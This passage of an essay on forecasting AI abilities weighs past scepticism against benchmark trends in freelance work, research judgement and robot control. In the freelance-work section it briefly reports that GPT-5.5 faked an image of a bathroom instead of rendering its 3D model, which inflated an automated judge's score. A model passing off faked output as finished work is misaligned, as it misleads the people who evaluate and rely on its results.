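| General household robots by the early 2020s | Sceptical roboticists | Right |

By this count, professionals' doubts were wrong in four of seven cases (57%). Even if these cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 18% to 90%, so such doubts could be usually right or nearly always wrong.

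The forecasts are not a random sample, and the four failures are not independent. The same family of language models produced the advances in conversation, mathematics and physics, so a sceptic who underestimated those models would have been wrong all four times. The three successes all involve physical equipment or patients, where mistakes have serious consequences, so the sample may effectively contain only two observations.

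Some of the doubters also thought the event unlikely rather than impossible. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the Millennium result alone does not prove that the LEAP specialists judged badly. Other doubters gave no date, so their forecasts can be proved wrong but never confirmed, as with the claim that robots will never do the housework.

Tournament questions are a fairer sample because the organisers chose them in advance. Results beat the typical forecast in 11 of 13 cases across the first year of Steinhardt's contest, the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament and the five benchmarks in the survey for 2025. The true rate for AI in general is probably lower. Two of the benchmarks appear twice, one result beat the forecast by less than a point, and all but one of the questions concerned tasks that a computer can set and mark. The forecasters might have looked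 too optimistic if the organisers had asked about laundry and hospital staffing as often as about exams.

The largest gap in the evidence is correct doubts that nobody wrote down. Every week, specialists presumably give an AI system a problem they expect it to fail, and move on when it does. Strominger's group did this in the spring of 2025, and we know about it only because the next model succeeded.

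## Forecasting abilities that professionals now discount

Some specialists now publish such failures. Staff at Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" do the staff's jobs. The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, thinks the best models are close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer but still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026).

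These few people follow AI closely, so they may not be typical of their professions. They limit their criticism to present models, and some expect the failures to end. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

The history of chatbots suggests five questions to ask about doubts like these.

1. Is the doubt about the goal, or about one method of reaching it? Loebner Prize transcripts were good evidence about handwritten rules and poor evidence about neural networks.
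2. Is there a graded measure, and is it moving? Without one, years of failure are compatible with rapid progress.
3. Are money and computing power growing? Language models improved partly because companies kept spending more on them.
4. Has anyone tested the newest model with good elicitation? GPT-4.5 did far better in a Turing test when it had a persona.
5. What result would change the doubter's mind? Someone who can't name one isn't making a forecast.

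The answers show how much weight a doubt deserves, but not when a capability will arrive. In 2012, Sergey Brin could probably have given encouraging answers to most of these questions about driverless cars. He would still have needed to estimate how reliable the cars had to be.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, illustrates the fourth question. Players have to work out how each game works. All the leading models scored below 1% at first, according to R&D World. The designers expected even models that could finish a game to need more moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, needed fewer moves than a person. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The scores from six months earlier gave almost no indication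 of either result.

Epoch AI's own tasks illustrate why the second question matters. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% when staff marked their work in detail. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the new Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Yet no model met the employee standard on any task, so the headline result was as discouraging as before. The remaining faults were fairly specific. Models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

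### Paid freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software on their own, on real freelance jobs such as animation, architecture and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. The index uses a threshold measure, under which an agent succeeds if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%.

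Scale AI, which helped develop the index, said at the time that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. It added that agents were already good at making images, sound and code from scratch, but mostly failed when a job required complicated editing or precise instructions. This was a reasonable description of the agents of 2025. An article from the United Nations University went further and suggested citing the study to anyone who predicted that AI would replace all remote workers within five years. One low score on a threshold measure was very weak evidence against that prediction, though the prediction may well fail.

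The score then rose quickly. The table combines results from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last three dates are based on when the models became available.

| Model | Approximate date | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
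| Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | By October 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The simplest way to estimate when an agent might reach 80% is to draw a straight line through the first and last scores, which are about 12.3 months apart.

(80 − 41.3) ÷ ((41.3 − 2.5) ÷ 12.3) ≈ 12 months

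A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually extrapolate the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Equal steps in log-odds produce an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 100%. The log-odds are −3.66 for 2.5%, −0.35 for 41.3% and 1.39 for 80%.

(1.39 + 0.35) ÷ ((3.66 − 0.35) ÷ 12.3) ≈ 6.5 months

So the straight line gives November 2027 and the log-odds give May 2027. The intermediate scores show how fragile these dates are.

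| Period used for the trend | Months to 80%, straight line | Months to 80%, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 23 | 7 |
| September to November 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole record | 12 | 6.5 |

The scores also provide a small test of the two methods. A forecaster who knew only the scores up to June would have predicted 23% for November with a straight line and 36% with log-odds. The actual score was 41.3%, so the log-odds method came closer, but one success is little reason to trust its next prediction.

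Part of the rise came from elicitation. For the models it tested around June, the Center for AI Safety used stronger software and gave each project up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. These changes probably helped a lot, but developers can gain from adding such a critic only once, so a trend that includes such gains may slow.

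The budget limit was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5. At a success rate of 15.8%, an employer would need about six attempts for each acceptable result, which could cost up to $950, more than the average professional's fee. With the same limit, a success rate of 41.3% would reduce the cost to about $360. A fairly modest technical improvement could therefore make the model worth paying for, although somebody would still have to check the failures.

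Both extrapolations assume that the remaining projects resemble the ones agents can already do. If agents instead succeeded on 69% of the projects in a group that makes up 60% of the index, and on none of the rest, their overall score would still be 41%, but it could not rise above 60% unless they learned to do the second group. An employer with four in five jobs in that second group would see a success rate of 14% today.

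AI itself could also change the mix of jobs. If clients stop hiring people for jobs that agents do well, freelancers will mainly see the jobs that agents do badly. An illustrator might then truthfully say that AI fails at nearly everything clients ask for, even as the total work for illustrators shrinks. Professionals' experience would become a worse guide to AI's overall ability just when that ability was improving fastest.

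How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours. Within programming alone, however, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI.

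Replacing the human evaluators with an AI would make the index cheaper, but it would have badly misled forecasters. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its 3D model. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them.

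The doubt that agents can do freelance work now looks weak. The newest models score much higher than those of a few months ago, and agents are getting cheaper relative to their success rate. A forecaster should expect agents to do most of these 240 projects acceptably within a year or two, but should be much less sure about any particular profession. An animator who doubts that agents can do their work could choose a few typical commissions and have clients judge each new model's attempts without knowing who made them.

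### Judging research proposals

People who accept that AI can carry out research often doubt that it can tell which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

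In August 2026, the best model, Fable 5, scored 60% on TASTE, and the team estimated that researchers would score 77%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%, and two others scored close to 50%.

The 92 pairs are too few to show that progress has stopped. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests. The test would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

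The comparison with people isn't quite fair either. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before their discussions, on a set that included many close calls, and the models had no such discussion. Fable 5 also got 69% right on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which suggests that it had more trouble comparing two answers to the same question.

AI has done much better where an experiment can settle whether an idea is good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. Public tests already existed for these, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the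 agents off with the researchers' ideas did not help.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose its experiments, and a separate program, identical for all models, ran them. A model that matches the best human expert's score with half the computing power for experiments gets a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

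The multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Over the ten months to October 2026, it doubled about 3.3 times, which would have taken 47 months at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method, progress was therefore about three years ahead of its trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. But Sherburn found no break when measuring the same models by their final scores. This is probably because research has diminishing returns, so a slightly better result can be worth several times as much computing power.

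Choosing a question is harder to test because there may be no score to check. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the general directions of research but were far behind on specific approaches. However, an excellent idea would count against a model in this test if no human researcher pursued it that year.

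Recent results have largely refuted doubts about models' research judgement on problems where experiments give a clear answer. Doubt is still reasonable for problems where researchers must rely on each other's opinions, but it rests on small or indirect tests, and a forecaster should not expect it to last just because TASTE scores have been flat since August. A better test would have several hundred pairs, let models discuss them, and give partial credit for how closely their scores followed the researchers'. If several generations of models made no progress on that test, the doubt would deserve much more weight.

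### Controlling robots

A language model can control a robot by looking at camera images and writing code, and in 2026 this began to work surprisingly well. Sceptics of household robots could point to the shortage of training data on touch, but their doubt would partly be about a different method, which is training robots on such data.

OpenAI mainly presented GPT-6 Astra as a model for work on computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how people noticed its skill at designing 3D objects and wondered whether it could handle real ones. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, and the fifth version was very good.

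In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a broader test in simulation. Models controlled a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. They practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code they had written, then tried it ten more times in new rooms.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and scored 71 out of 100 with partial credit. Fable 5.2 succeeded 43 times and scored 57.5. These averages combine tasks that are nearly solved with others on which there has been almost no progress. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, which suggests that the 2016 panel was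 too optimistic about folding it.

Tests on physical robots suggest that AI models may soon be able to handle soft objects. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports results from the robotics company XDOF. On 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times, the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

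In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, measures the change with an index of relative ability that combines many tests. The index rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the following three months. At the earlier exponential rate, a ninefold gain would have taken 2.5 years, so progress was a little over two years ahead of its trend. There had been no measurable progress on precision tasks all year, so there is no earlier rate to compare with.

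Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues, the best system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Three months of data is very little to base such a forecast on, and much of the gain came from two new models. Their developers may have found an improvement they can't easily repeat.

Even a 90% success rate would be too low for most homes. At that rate, a robot that puts away 20 dishes a day would break two of them. If it broke only one in a thousand, it would break about seven a year, which many families might accept. People must also be able to afford the robot and be safe around it.

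It is no longer reasonable to doubt that language models can control robots at all. There is more reason to doubt that they can control general household robots, because that requires reliability as well as ability. A robot that loaded dishwashers in hundreds of unfamiliar kitchens would be evidence against this second doubt, if its breakage rate were published and the results weren't limited to its best attempts.

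### Patel and Erdil

People who follow all this evidence still disagree about how soon AI will match experts generally. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

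Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Full automation includes much work that requires more than expertise, as Hinton discovered with radiologists. Patel's inference from mathematics is also stronger for some kinds of research than others. An experiment in AI research may need expensive computing power, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker for judging whether a question was worth asking.

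Patel's forecast about AI researchers will be the easiest to check. If, at the end of 2028, AI companies still depend on people to choose their most important experiments, he will have been too optimistic. Erdil's 20% estimate will be harder to judge, since no single outcome can prove it wrong.
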